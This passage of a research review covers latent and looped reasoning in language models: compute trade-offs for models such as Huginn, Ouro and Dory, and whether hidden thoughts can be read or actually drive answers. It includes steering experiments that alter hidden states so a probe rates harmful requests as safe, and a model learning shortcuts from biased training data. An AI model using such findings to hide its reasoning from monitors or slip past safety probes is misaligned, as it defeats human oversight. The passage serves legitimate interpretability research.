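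The best length also depends on the question. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) used instructions to vary how long models reasoned on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and grouped the problems by how much reasoning they usually took. No single length was best for all of them. In the hardest group, no length was clearly best, and longer reasoning could lower accuracy. Extra length therefore does not always help written chain-of-thought, just as extra latent thoughts do not always help CODI.

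Another way to use a larger budget is to make several attempts at each problem. Wang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each GSM8K problem and counted it as solved if at least one was correct. For 1B models, the score rose from 50.0% to 93.2% with written reasoning, from 36.2% to 80.6% with PLaT and from 54.6% to 72.4% with CODI. CODI may gain least because it repeats the same thoughts each time and samples only the answer. A real system would still need a way to recognize the correct attempt.

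None of these studies tests latent and written reasoning over the same range of budgets until both level off. Xu and Sato's experiments on synthetic tasks come close, but eight steps was the only budget they tested for both methods. FLaRe's developers list improvement with extra compute as one of five requirements for latent reasoning, and report that FLaRe meets it better than earlier latent methods. That comparison doesn't show whether the best latent method would improve as much as a model that reasons in writing and is also given more time. The evidence on long written reasoning comes largely from models built for it and problems as hard as AIME, while the experiments that vary the latent budget mostly use school arithmetic and models of 3 billion parameters or fewer. Plotting the two sets of results together would mix the effect of the reasoning method with differences in the models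 and problems.

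## Do looped language models gain more than their compute costs?

Most of the latent methods so far start from small existing models and fine-tune them on narrow tasks. Researchers have also pretrained language models with loops, in some cases on trillions of tokens. These models still write text, including long chains of thought, but they run some or all of their layers several times before each token. They perform better than ordinary models with the same number of parameters, but whether they perform better at equal compute depends on the task and on how much text they write.

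### Huginn and Ouro

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, introduced Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters and trained on 800 billion tokens. A few layers called the prelude turn the text into vectors e. A recurrent block R then runs r times, and a final group of layers, the coda C, makes the prediction:

s₀ = random noise

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, …, r

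prediction = C(sᵣ)

Huginn's training varied the number of loops at random, so a user can choose the number when running the model. Its scores on reasoning benchmarks rose with more loops, up to a compute load that Geiping and colleagues equate with that of a 50-billion-parameter model.

*On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning* (Arike, 2025) compares Huginn with OLMo, a family of open 7-billion-parameter models. Huginn roughly matched the first OLMo on general knowledge and beat two later versions in maths and coding, but it was worse than OLMo 2. It has half as many parameters, but at its maximum load it does about seven times as much arithmetic per token. Its training data were also heavily curated, which could explain some of its strength in maths. Huginn's twin without recurrence is a better control. Huginn clearly beat it on GSM8K, so the loops help, but the twin also did less computation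 per token.

Ouro, the model family in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, loops its whole stack of layers four times. The developers began with eight loops, but training became unstable. After each loop t, a small gate outputs a probability λₜ of stopping, so the probability of stopping at exactly that loop is:

p(t) = λₜ (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₜ₋₁)

The last loop takes whatever probability remains. If ℓₜ is the loss from predicting the next token after loop t, the training loss for each token is:

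Σₜ p(t) ℓₜ − β H(p)

H is the entropy of the stopping probabilities, and β sets its weight. Without the entropy term, the later loops would get more training, improve, and receive still more probability, until the model always used all its loops.

Ouro's developers report that it matches ordinary models two to three times its size. The table compares Ouro's base models with two from Qwen3. The compute figures are the author's own estimates, assuming two FLOPs per parameter per loop to run a model and six to train it.

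| | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs per token (billions) | 11 | 8 | 21 | 16 |
| Training tokens (trillions) | 7.7 | 36 | 7.7 | 36 |
| Training FLOPs (10²³) | 3.6 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 17 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| MATH-500 | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |

Ouro needs about a third more arithmetic per token than the larger models, but training it took less than half as much arithmetic. The large apparent gain may come only partly from looping, because Ouro's later training stages concentrated on maths, code and worked solutions, which could account for much of its lead on MATH-500. Separating the effect of looping from that of the training data would take an unlooped model trained on the same data.

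*LoopMTP* (Shomali, Frey and colleagues, 2026) compares looped models with 260 million parameters to an unlooped one with 266 million, all trained on the same 6.8 billion tokens. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks was 46.3% without loops, 48.5% with three and 50.0% with nine. But the nine-loop model runs its whole stack of layers nine times, and an unlooped model with that much compute could be much larger.

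### What one more loop is worth

*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) compares looped and ordinary language models at equal compute. Each of its main models runs 20 layers per token. The ordinary version has 20 distinct layers. The looped versions have two distinct layers at each end and fill the middle with eight layers run twice, four run four times, or two run eight times. At the same width, all four versions take nearly the same compute to train and run, but the looped ones have fewer parameters.

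They trained 116 models on six compute budgets and fitted one formula to all of them:

L = E + A (N_once + r^φ N_rec)^(−α) + B D^(−β)

L is the loss on unseen text, D is the number of training tokens, and r is the number of loops. N_once is the number of parameters that run once per token, and N_rec is the number in the loop. E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The exponent φ measures how much the extra runs help: at 0 they would add nothing, and at 1 a block run r times would be as good as r distinct blocks. The fitted value of φ was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

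An ordinary model with 1 billion parameters in 20 layers has 50 million per layer. The four-loop version stores eight layers, four that run once and four shared layers that run four times each. With a small connecting layer, it has about 410 million parameters. Since 4^0.46 is about 1.89, the four shared layers are equivalent to 7.6 distinct ones. Adding the four that run once gives 11.6 layers, or 580 million parameters. The looped model therefore predicts text as well as an ordinary 580-million-parameter model trained on the same tokens, but takes as much compute to train and run as the 1-billion-parameter model. Looping increases its effective size by 40%, but it uses over 70% more compute than the ordinary model it matches.

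Models with two loops came closest to the ordinary models. At equal training compute, their loss was 0.03 to 0.06 nats higher (nats are the usual unit of loss), compared with 0.09 to 0.12 nats higher for models with eight loops. When Schwethelm and colleagues trained a four-loop model and an ordinary model with about 20 times the largest compute budget of their other runs, the four-loop model's loss was still 0.06 nats higher.

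φ depends on the model's design and training. Passing two parallel streams of hidden states between loops raised it to 0.65, and the two-loop model then matched or beat the ordinary one at some budgets, though the ordinary model didn't get a similar upgrade. φ fell to 0.38 when gradients reached only the later loops, a common way to save training compute that Huginn also uses. Large looped models trained this way may therefore gain less from each loop than they could.

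If the formula held for Ouro, four loops over the whole stack would make it equivalent to a model 1.9 times its size (author's own calculation), slightly below the two to three times its developers report. Ouro is far outside the range of the fitted data, so this is only a rough check. Loops may also help some tasks more than they help average loss. Refitting φ to individual tasks gave 0.58 for factual knowledge and 0.71 for reading comprehension. The results on maths problems and simple reasoning tasks were too noisy to fit.

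### Loops or distinct layers?

*How to Loop Your Transformer*, from Meta, also favours distinct layers when training compute is the limit. Its models have up to a billion parameters and up to 32 loops. Looping the whole stack gave the lowest loss for a fixed number of parameters, while looping only the middle layers used training compute more efficiently. The gains shrank with each added loop and eventually reversed.

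The Meta researchers suspected that later loops need different weights from earlier ones, so they gave each loop its own small adjustments. This lowered the loss and added only 1% to 4% to the parameter count of a 300-million-parameter model. But doubling the number of distinct layers lowered the loss further at comparable training FLOPs, with 51% more parameters.

Looping saved compute in small models that had already trained on a lot of text. Two-loop models trained on 80 tokens per parameter used about as much compute as ordinary models trained on 160, but needed fewer FLOPs to reach a given loss. A second loop was therefore a better use of compute than more text. A larger ordinary model might have been better than either, if there is enough memory for it.

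Loops may help more on reasoning tasks. Saunshi and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of layers a model runs added about the same number of points to accuracy. On simple reasoning tasks, doubling depth with loops added 1.19 times as many points as doubling it with distinct layers. Schwethelm and colleagues tested similar tasks and found no difference larger than the variation between training runs.

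The clearest gain comes from a task designed to require many dependent steps. *SanSi* (2026) uses chains in which each person says that another tells the truth or lies, and the model has to work out whether the last person is truthful. SanSi could handle chains of 3 after one loop, 6 after two and 11 after four. Qwen3.5-4B, which has three times as many parameters but answers in a single pass, could handle only chains of 3. With two loops, SanSi does at most about two thirds of the larger model's arithmetic (author's own estimate), so here looping achieved more with less compute. But on chains of 9 to 16, longer than any in training, eight loops reached only 72.6%, where guessing gives 50%, and further loops didn't help.

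### Cost per token times length of trace

When models write out their reasoning, the cost of one token is only half of the calculation. The cost of a whole answer is roughly:

FLOPs ≈ 2 × parameters × loops × tokens written

A looped model that costs 2.63 times as much per token breaks even only if its answers are 38% as long.

In *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, Williams and Tureci (2026) compared the reasoning version of Ouro 2.6B with two Qwen3 models on the 30 problems of AIME 2026. They also trained the models further with reinforcement learning. GRPO, the standard method, rewards only the prediction after the last loop. Their method, RLTT, spreads the reward over the predictions after every loop, so it works only on looped models. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

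| Model | No further training | GRPO | RLTT | Ouro's FLOPs per token, relative to this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 2.6B | 6.7 | 16.7 | 26.7 | 1× |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.3 | 3.3 | – | 2.63× |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | 6.75× |

The best Ouro model solved eight problems, and Qwen3 4B solved one. But Williams and Tureci limited every answer to 3,072 tokens, which is very short for AIME. On the 2024 problems, Qwen3 4B scored 3.3% in their tests and 61.3% in the Ouro developers' tests, so the limit probably explains most of its failure. An equal-compute comparison would have allowed Qwen3 4B about 8,100 tokens and Qwen3 1.7B about 20,700.

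The MATH-500 results allow a fairer comparison because they include Ouro at several token limits. If the same compute ratio applies, generating 1,024 tokens with Ouro takes about as much compute as generating 2,700 with Qwen3 4B, which is close to Qwen3's limit of 3,072.

| Model | Token limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, GRPO | 3,072 | 62.2 |
| Ouro 2.6B, GRPO | 1,024 | 42.4 |
| Ouro 2.6B, GRPO | 3,072 | 79.0 |
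| Ouro 2.6B, RLTT | 1,024 | 78.4 |
| Ouro 2.6B, RLTT | 3,072 | 87.4 |

With GRPO training, Ouro scores 17 points higher than Qwen3 4B at the same token limit but 20 points lower at roughly equal compute. With RLTT, it scores 16 points higher even at roughly equal compute, because RLTT trained it to finish in far fewer tokens. The compute match is approximate because it is based on token limits rather than average lengths. GRPO did not improve Qwen3 4B, which scored 63.0% without it, and a method that trained Qwen3 to be brief might have helped it too.

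Looping can also use more memory. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that standard implementations store separate keys and values for every loop. Schwethelm and colleagues calculate that an 80 GB accelerator could hold 105 sequences of about 4,000 tokens for an ordinary 1.1-billion-parameter model, but only 16 for an eight-loop model of the same size. Dory, a newer looped model, can save memory by keeping only the last loop's keys and values. *Dory1.0-4B* (Fishman, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that this changed benchmark scores by between −2.1 and +0.4 points at four loops.

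### Do loops replace written reasoning?

In a comment on Arike's review, the writer nostalgebraist asked whether latent and written reasoning are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, a looped model will write less because its loops do the same reasoning, but if they are complements, the loops will make writing more valuable. nostalgebraist gave the example of GPT-4, which could presumably do some problems in one pass that GPT-3.5 had to write out. People gave GPT-4 harder problems rather than asking for less written reasoning.

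nostalgebraist also suggested that text might remain useful however many loops a model has, because a written trace, unlike a loop, adds room for intermediate results as the problem grows.

Extra loops did not make up for the loss of written steps in Huginn. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) gave the model GSM8K problems, told it not to write out steps, and increased the number of loops. Its scores stayed well below those with written steps, which were 24.9% or 38.1% depending on how strictly answers were matched. nostalgebraist saw a hint in Huginn's published results that loops and written steps complement each other, since written steps helped Huginn more than they helped other models, and helped it more as the number of loops increased. Arike doubted the comparison with other models because the larger OLMo models gained nothing from written steps, which is unusual.

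Dory, a looped model built by Fishman and colleagues at NVIDIA, provides better evidence. It has 4 billion parameters and 72 layers, and the middle 40 layers can run up to four times. The researchers tested it as an agent, which repeatedly writes some reasoning, takes an action and reads the result. The tests were GDPval-AA (office work), Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) and τ³-Banking (customer service). GDPval-AA scores are Elo ratings, and the others are percentages. The last column counts only the compute for generating tokens.

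| Task | Score, 1 loop | Score, 4 loops | Tokens per attempt, 1 loop | Tokens per attempt, 4 loops | Compute, 4 loops relative to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | 815 | 967 | 212,000 | 85,000 | 1.07× |
| Terminal-Bench | 12.5 | 22.2 | 109,000 | 54,000 | 1.32× |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 50.3 | 61.8 | 33,600 | 24,800 | 1.97× |
| τ³-Banking | 11.6 | 14.7 | 23,000 | 17,600 | 2.04× |

Dory uses 2.67 times as much compute per token with four loops as with one, but it generates so many fewer tokens that GDPval-AA takes only 7% more compute, and it scores much better. Across the four tasks, two loops use 3% to 25% more compute than one and provide 42% to 86% of the improvement from four. The calculation leaves out the compute for reading documents and tool results, which loops also increase for each token.

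The loops replace some writing, but often indirectly, by reducing the number of actions Dory needs. On GDPval-AA, the number of turns fell from 116 to 49, while the text per turn fell by only 5%. On τ³-Banking, where the simulated customer largely determines the number of turns, the text per turn fell by 18%.

The one-loop baseline is the same trained model run with a single loop, so the comparison can't show whether an ordinary model with the same training budget would do better. The loops also explain only part of Dory's lead over other models. Across 12 benchmarks, Dory averages 40.6 with four loops and 35.2 with one, while Qwen3.5-4B averages 28.5. The extra loops didn't improve Dory's accuracy on a test of general knowledge, which was 10.0% with one loop and with four. This fits the finding from Ouro's developers that looped and ordinary models both store about two bits of knowledge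 per parameter, and that loops help models combine facts rather than remember them.

Williams and Tureci's MATH-500 results let us compare extra loops with longer text. Two loops with a limit of 2,048 tokens use about as much compute as four loops with a limit of 1,024. Ouro trained with GRPO scored 66.2% with two loops and the longer limit, and 42.4% with four loops and the shorter one. With RLTT, the scores were 81.2% and 78.4%. So longer text helped more than the third and fourth loops, especially for the GRPO model, which hadn't learned to be brief. But longer text couldn't replace the second loop, since the RLTT model scored only 37.4% with one loop and 2,048 tokens.

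Many of the later loops may be wasted on easy tokens. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) found that in six of eight looped models, 76% to 89% of tokens reached their final form in the first loop. It also reports that Ouro's reasoning models performed best after one loop and got worse with each additional loop. This seems to conflict with Williams and Tureci's results, in which a single loop was by far the worst setting.

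In theory, loops could do much more of the reasoning. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) constructs a model that does L steps of a computation for each token it writes, so the text shows only every L-th step. It is a conjecture that real models would learn to do this. On present evidence, loops shorten the text needed for a given task, but the best scores still come from using both loops and text. Testing whether each makes the other more valuable would require varying the number of loops and the length of the text independently. For Ouro on MATH-500, the missing measurement is two loops with 1,024 tokens, which would show whether doubling the text helps more with four loops than with two.

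## Can the hidden steps be read, and do they drive the answer?

Researchers can often read intermediate results in the hidden states of a latent reasoning model that does arithmetic, especially if its training put them there. But a readable state may have little effect on the answer, and models that never feed a hidden state back as input can look just as readable.

### Ways to read a hidden state

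The simplest method is vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens. It multiplies a hidden state by the model's output matrix, as if the model were about to write a token, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. It needs no extra training. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, point out that it shows only single tokens and misses information stored in directions that don't line up with the vocabulary. A hidden state may therefore contain information even when the listed tokens make no sense.

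A probe is a small, usually linear classifier that learns to predict one property, such as the result of the second step, from a hidden state. Probes can find information that projection misses, but a researcher has to decide in advance what to look for.

Auxiliary decoders, such as those in SIM-CoT and PLaT, can produce whole steps, but they may also do some of the reasoning themselves. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* gives an example from a version of LOTUS with a decoder. The correct next token ranked first 84.3% of the time when the decoder was given the correct tokens before it, but 64.5% of the time when the decoder had to continue from its own output. The hidden states were the same in both cases, so the difference of about 20 points came from the correct text.

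### Reading LOTUS

LOTUS needs no separate decoder because each of its latent positions stands for one token of a written solution. When Fan, Svete and Lee projected the final hidden states of the 3B model onto the vocabulary, the corresponding token from the written solution ranked first at 70.9% of positions and in the top five at 85.8%.

Some of the mismatches are valid steps from another solution. In the problem about James's sprints, the reference solution starts with 3 × 3 = 9, but the first latent block reads 3 × 60 = 180 and the second reads 180 × 3 = 540, which is the correct answer. No steps remain after that, and the later blocks contain nonsense such as "540*540=540".

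The step loss trained the model to make its steps readable in this way, so the 70.9% mostly measures how well that training worked. Without the step loss, the correct token ranked first at only 9.4% of positions, but a model trained without it still solved 63.3% of GSM8K problems. A looped model can evidently solve most of these problems without leaving steps that projection can find.

A harder test is whether LOTUS's hidden states also contain steps it wasn't trained on. Fan, Svete and Lee took 341 questions from the training set and found a second valid solution to each by sampling from a larger Llama model. They looked in the hidden states for numbers that appeared only in the second solution. In one question, a bus driver drives 2 hours a day, at 12 km/h on three days and 9 km/h on two. The training solution adds up the hours first (3 × 2 = 6, then 6 × 12 = 72). The alternative works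 out daily distances of 24 km and 18 km. At one latent position, 24 was the most likely token, with a probability of 77%, and at another, 18 was the second most likely, with 14%.

Over all 341 questions, 15.3% of the alternative numbers ranked first at some position and 64.0% reached the top five. The researchers also took each number's log-likelihood at the position where it was most probable. The averages correspond to probabilities of about 93% for numbers from the training solution, 1.4% for numbers from the alternative solution and 0.03% for numbers from unrelated questions.

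The unrelated numbers are a weak control. Both 24 and 18 are products of two numbers in the question, so they might appear because the model multiplies nearby numbers, whether or not the product is useful. A better control would be numbers that are just as easy to compute but aren't part of any valid solution, such as 60 (5 × 12).

LOTUS's wrong answers show that the correct steps can be readable in its hidden states without leading to the correct answer. In one problem, Melanie sells a third of her vacuum cleaners, then two more, then half of the rest, and has 5 left. Working backwards gives 10, 12 and then 18, the number she started with. All three numbers appear in LOTUS's last block, but the model answered 30. Fan, Svete and Lee describe their readouts as diagnostic and caution that a noisy readout is compatible with a correct answer. They didn't change the hidden states to test the effect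 on the answer.

### Reading Coconut and CODI

Coconut and CODI get no reward for thoughts that project onto the right tokens, so they are a better test of whether readable steps arise without that reward. Dilgren and Wiegreffe asked whether the models need their thoughts, whether the thoughts contain the known solution, and whether a researcher can recover a solution without knowing it in advance. They used both methods to train GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, with six thoughts each, for GSM8K, ProntoQA and ProsQA.

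To answer the first question, they ended the thinking early and checked when the answer stopped changing. On ProsQA and ProntoQA, the answer was almost always settled before the first thought, which agrees with what Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found when they deleted the thoughts. On GSM8K, models needed more of their reasoning. The table shows how much of their reasoning models used, on average, before the answer settled.

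| Base model | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91% | 23% | 38% |

Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore looked for solutions only on GSM8K. They took the ten highest-ranked tokens at each latent position and searched backwards from the answer. They counted a solution as found if each step's input numbers appeared before its result.

In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, 3 and 10 rank near the top at the first latent position, and 30 ranks first at the second. Then 5 and 8 rank near the top at the fourth position, and 40 ranks first at the fifth. The last position gives 70.

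That model's thoughts contained a complete valid solution for 65% of the problems it answered correctly, or 93% if the search could also take starting numbers from the question. The other three models reached 65% to 71% with numbers from the question but 8% to 17% without them, because their thoughts mostly contain results and not the numbers used to calculate them. When models answered incorrectly, the search found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time.

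The test behind these rates is somewhat lenient. The search ignores plus and times signs, which the thoughts rarely contain, so it checks for the right numbers in a plausible order but not for the operations. If a problem has only one step and the search can use numbers from the question, any correct answer counts as a complete solution. As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for solutions to five other problems and found at least one of them only 2% to 8% of the time. But those solutions usually end in a different number, so many may have failed at the first check.

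Dilgren and Wiegreffe's third experiment is stronger because it tests predictions. They took the top number at a latent position, listed the calculations that could have produced it, and tested each by editing the question. If a thought contains 10 × 3 = 30, then changing Carmen's three crosswords to five should change the 30 to 50. They tried three such edits per step on 460 suitable problems.

For the GPT-2 Coconut model, every step of a solution could be confirmed for 93% of correct answers when at least one of three edits had to work, and for 67% when all three did. The rate for wrong answers was up to 62 percentage points lower. CODI's results were similar on GPT-2 and Llama, but Coconut's rate was up to 49 points lower on Llama than on GPT-2, which put it below 50%.

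Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that these models mostly carry out recognizable solutions, and that finding a readable one is a sign that the answer is right. They add that this may result from training on written solutions. Models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining might be much harder to read.

The edits show that a thought responds to the question in the way its decoded content predicts, but not that the answer depends on the thought. Changing the number of crosswords changes the question, which the model can still attend to when it answers. The edit could therefore change the 30 to 50 and the answer to 90 by two separate routes.

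### The same patterns without feedback

Aswal and colleagues asked whether readable patterns are evidence of latent reasoning. They compared Coconut and CODI with the pause-as-thought control and with the version of Coconut trained on a mixed curriculum. They also applied the same readouts to a written-reasoning model and to a base model not trained on the task, forcing both to process extra thought positions.

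Aswal and colleagues began with the search that Hao and colleagues described in Coconut. After a given number of thoughts, they forced the model to write "Every" and compared the probabilities it gave to the categories one step further from the start. If Coconut searches the graph, its probabilities should be spread over many candidates at first and then concentrate on those that lead to the target. The table gives the GPT-2 results for ProsQA. "Correct first" is how often the top candidate led to the target, and "spread" is 1 when all candidates are equally probable and 0 when one has all the probability.

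| Model | Accuracy | Correct first, 1 thought | Correct first, 4 thoughts | Spread, 1 thought | Spread, 4 thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 65.1 | 92.9 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4 | 64.9 | 97.3 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Coconut, mixed curriculum | 96.0 | 90.7 | 70.9 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 64.4 | 78.6 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Coconut shows the expected pattern, but so does pause-as-thought, which has no feedback. Coconut with the mixed curriculum has feedback, but its thoughts get worse at picking the right candidate. It still answers 96% of the problems correctly. The pattern seems to come from the curriculum, and a model can do well without showing the pattern.

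The early "superposition" is also weaker than the even spread across candidates suggests. After one thought, the candidates' combined probability in Coconut rounds to 0.00, so the spread only compares options that were all very unlikely.

The pattern can't be evidence that the search happens through the fed-back thoughts. Coconut might still search, and the pause-as-thought model might also search, inside its layers.

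Their second case was the idea that CODI's thoughts serve as a scratchpad, storing the results of successive steps. On GPT-2, every other CODI thought decodes to a correct intermediate result on about 70% to 75% of problems, while the thoughts in between do so on fewer than 1%. Coconut and the written-reasoning model also alternate, though less sharply. On Llama, CODI's regular alternation disappears.

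Aswal and colleagues also found that thoughts rarely match the written steps in order. That test is harsh on CODI, because if every second thought holds no result, the second result will appear in the third thought.

Across models, the readability of latent steps is a poor predictor of accuracy. The next table shows how often a latent position on GSM8K decoded to a correct intermediate result, and the model's accuracy with and without its latent thoughts.

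| Base model | Method | Readable positions | Accuracy | Accuracy without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Pause-as-thought | 62.1 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 45.4 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| GPT-2 | Coconut, mixed curriculum | 42.1 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 41.5 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Pause-as-thought | 58.2 | 26.8 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Coconut | 72.5 | 33.2 | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Coconut, mixed curriculum | 9.0 | 51.7 | 49.4 |
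| Llama 3.2 1B | CODI | 30.2 | 44.6 | 23.5 |

On GPT-2, the model with the most readable thoughts has the lowest accuracy, and the highest accuracy comes from the model with the least readable thoughts. On Llama, the mixed-curriculum model has the highest accuracy and hardly any readable thoughts. The Llama base model, with no latent training, has readable results at 30.7% of its forced thought positions, about the same share as CODI. The base model may just be repeating numbers from the question, some of which happen to match intermediate results.

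Attention is no better as evidence, because the untrained models also attended a good deal to their forced thought positions, which they had never learned to use.

### What deleting the thoughts shows

Deleting the thoughts is a more direct test of whether a model needs them. Without them, Coconut's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 97.8% on ProsQA, a difference of only one problem, but from 35.7% to 7.7% on GSM8K.

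The GSM8K drop shows that Coconut relies on having its thoughts, but it exaggerates how much they contribute. A GPT-2 model trained to answer directly gets about 17%, so the lack of thoughts alone doesn't explain a fall to 7.7%. By the end of its training, Coconut always has thoughts before the answer, so it may do badly without them partly because the input looks unfamiliar. In an extreme case, the Llama pause-as-thought model lost 23 points when Aswal and colleagues removed its placeholders, even though these can't carry a hidden state from one pass to the next.

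The mixed-curriculum model may have the opposite problem. On GPT-2, it scored 8 points higher without its latent thoughts. Its training kept returning to earlier stages, including problems with fully written solutions, so without latent thoughts it may have gone back to writing out its steps. Its score without them, 39.1%, is close to the 41.9% that written reasoning scored in the same study.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to avoid the unfamiliar input by training each model to answer in three ways: directly, with written steps, or with latent thoughts. On GSM8K, CODI on GPT-2 scored 5.9 points higher with latent thoughts than with direct answers. In the other three models, the difference was between −2.4 and +0.9 points. The thoughts may contribute little beyond what the training teaches, or they may just be worse in these models than in models trained only for latent reasoning. CODI on Llama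 scored 56.0% with latent thoughts when trained only for latent reasoning, but 33.7% when trained to answer in all three ways.

### Transplanting thoughts

To find out whether the content of the thoughts matters, a researcher has to keep them in place and change what they contain. Aswal and colleagues did this with causal tracing, which takes three runs:

1. Run the model on one problem and record its hidden states.
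2. Run it on a second problem with a different answer.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace the hidden states at chosen positions with those from the first.

If the model's output in the third run moves towards the first problem's answer, the transplanted states carry information that the model uses. The measure is:

recovery = 1 − D(third run) / D(second run)

D is the KL divergence between a run's output probabilities and those of the first run. Recovery is 1 if the transplant fully restores the first answer, 0 if it does nothing, and negative if it moves the output further from the first run's.

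For Coconut on GPT-2, their averages give the following recovery rates (author's own calculation):

| Transplanted positions | ProsQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The whole question | 90% | 52% |
| All the thoughts | 7% | 69% |
| The best single thought | 7% | 40% |

On ProsQA, Coconut's answer depends on the question and hardly at all on the latent thoughts. On GSM8K, thoughts from one problem can shift the model towards that problem's answer even when it is given a different question. This is the best evidence that Coconut's thoughts contain information it uses for arithmetic.

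The result doesn't carry over to Llama, the larger model. Transplanting all of Coconut's thoughts there recovered about 20% by the same calculation, an effect Aswal and colleagues describe as negligible. Yet this model had the most readable thoughts of all eight, and deleting them lowered its score by 21 points. The model needs thoughts to be present, and they contain recognizable results, but their content has little influence on the answer. The readability and deletion tests alone would have made a convincing case for latent reasoning. CODI's thoughts did strongly affect the answer on both base models.

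Aswal and colleagues then looked for the parts of a thought that matter most. They measured how the loss would change if each thought moved slightly in each direction, and selected the directions that accounted for 95% of the effect. For Coconut on GSM8K, these made up about 127 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Removing those directions cut accuracy from 35.7% to 9.2%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 34.6%. CODI lost 6 points, and pause-as-thought lost 3.

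On ProsQA, removing Coconut's most sensitive directions changed nothing. Amplifying them had an effect only when it was extreme. It changed 2.4% of the answers at 25 times their normal size, 17.2% at 50 times and 34.4% at 100 times. Random directions never changed more than 1.2%.

Aswal and colleagues conclude from this that thoughts influence a model's answer to varying degrees, and that even thoughts the model doesn't need may have some effect. A model may also have several ways to reach an answer, so it may use its thoughts when they are available even if it can answer without them.

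The GSM8K results support this view well, since the effects range from small to large across models. The ProsQA results support it less well. The sensitive directions make up only 2.6% of a thought's length, so amplifying them 100 times makes them more than twice as long as the whole original thought, which is unlike anything the model encounters in normal use. The experiment shows that changing the thoughts can change the answer, but it doesn't show that the thoughts ordinarily help determine it.

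### Steering, swapping and shortcuts

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* compares the same interventions on latent thoughts and written steps in larger models. Zhang and colleagues trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ProntoQA, using either written reasoning or Coconut with five thoughts.

In the steering experiment, the models received harmful requests. A linear probe estimated from the hidden states whether a request was harmful, and the researchers changed those states just enough for the probe to classify it as safe. GPT-4o judged whether the model's response changed as intended. For Llama 3 8B, steering worked 50% of the time when applied to the written steps and 5% when applied to the thoughts. For Llama 2 7B, the rates were 58% and 0%. The gap was small for Qwen 2.5 7B (12% and 10%). Falcon 3 7B was hard to steer even when the researchers applied the change to every token.

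Steering a model towards a happier personality gave a clearer result. Changing the written steps raised the share of happy responses in all four models, from 8% to 94% in Qwen's case. Changing the thoughts moved that share by less than 5 percentage points in every model.

Zhang and colleagues ran the swapping experiment on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They gave each model the reasoning from a different question.

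| Model | Written: accuracy before → after | Written: answers changed | Coconut: accuracy before → after | Coconut: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4 | 52.8% | 60.9 → 61.0 | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3 | 73.1% | 39.7 → 40.6 | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3 | 62.3% | 71.3 → 69.9 | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.9% | 74.4 → 71.0 | 23.1% |

Coconut's answers barely get worse when its latent thoughts come from the wrong question, whereas written reasoning about the wrong question makes answers much worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Coconut's thoughts are placeholders and that the base model does the reasoning elsewhere.

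That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. The models learned to produce thoughts on ProntoQA, a task that Coconut can solve without them, and were then tested on harmful requests, opinion questions and general knowledge. There was little reason to expect the thoughts to contain anything useful in those tests. Coconut's GSM8K thoughts passed a similar transplant test on GPT-2. Written reasoning also usually takes up many more than five positions, so an intervention on it has more chances to work.

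In their second set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested whether Coconut learns shortcuts. They trained Llama 3 8B on a version of MMLU in which C was the correct option about 75% of the time, then tested it on questions whose correct answers were spread evenly across the options. When the model was wrong, it chose C about 70% of the time, compared with about 30% after normal training.

They also used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. Before each training question, they added a long passage that was related to the correct answer but didn't state it. The trained model scored close to 100% when the passage pointed to the right answer, 13% when there was no passage, and almost 0% when the passage pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained without these passages scored a little over 60% in all three conditions.

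The model began to rely mainly on the shortcut when latent thoughts were first added to training. After the first epoch, which used only written steps, about 20% of its errors on misleading passages followed the passage. From the second epoch, nearly all did. The timing suggests that the latent thoughts may have caused this, but the model had also seen the biased data twice by then. Isolating their effect would have required a second model that kept writing its steps and trained on the same data for just as long.

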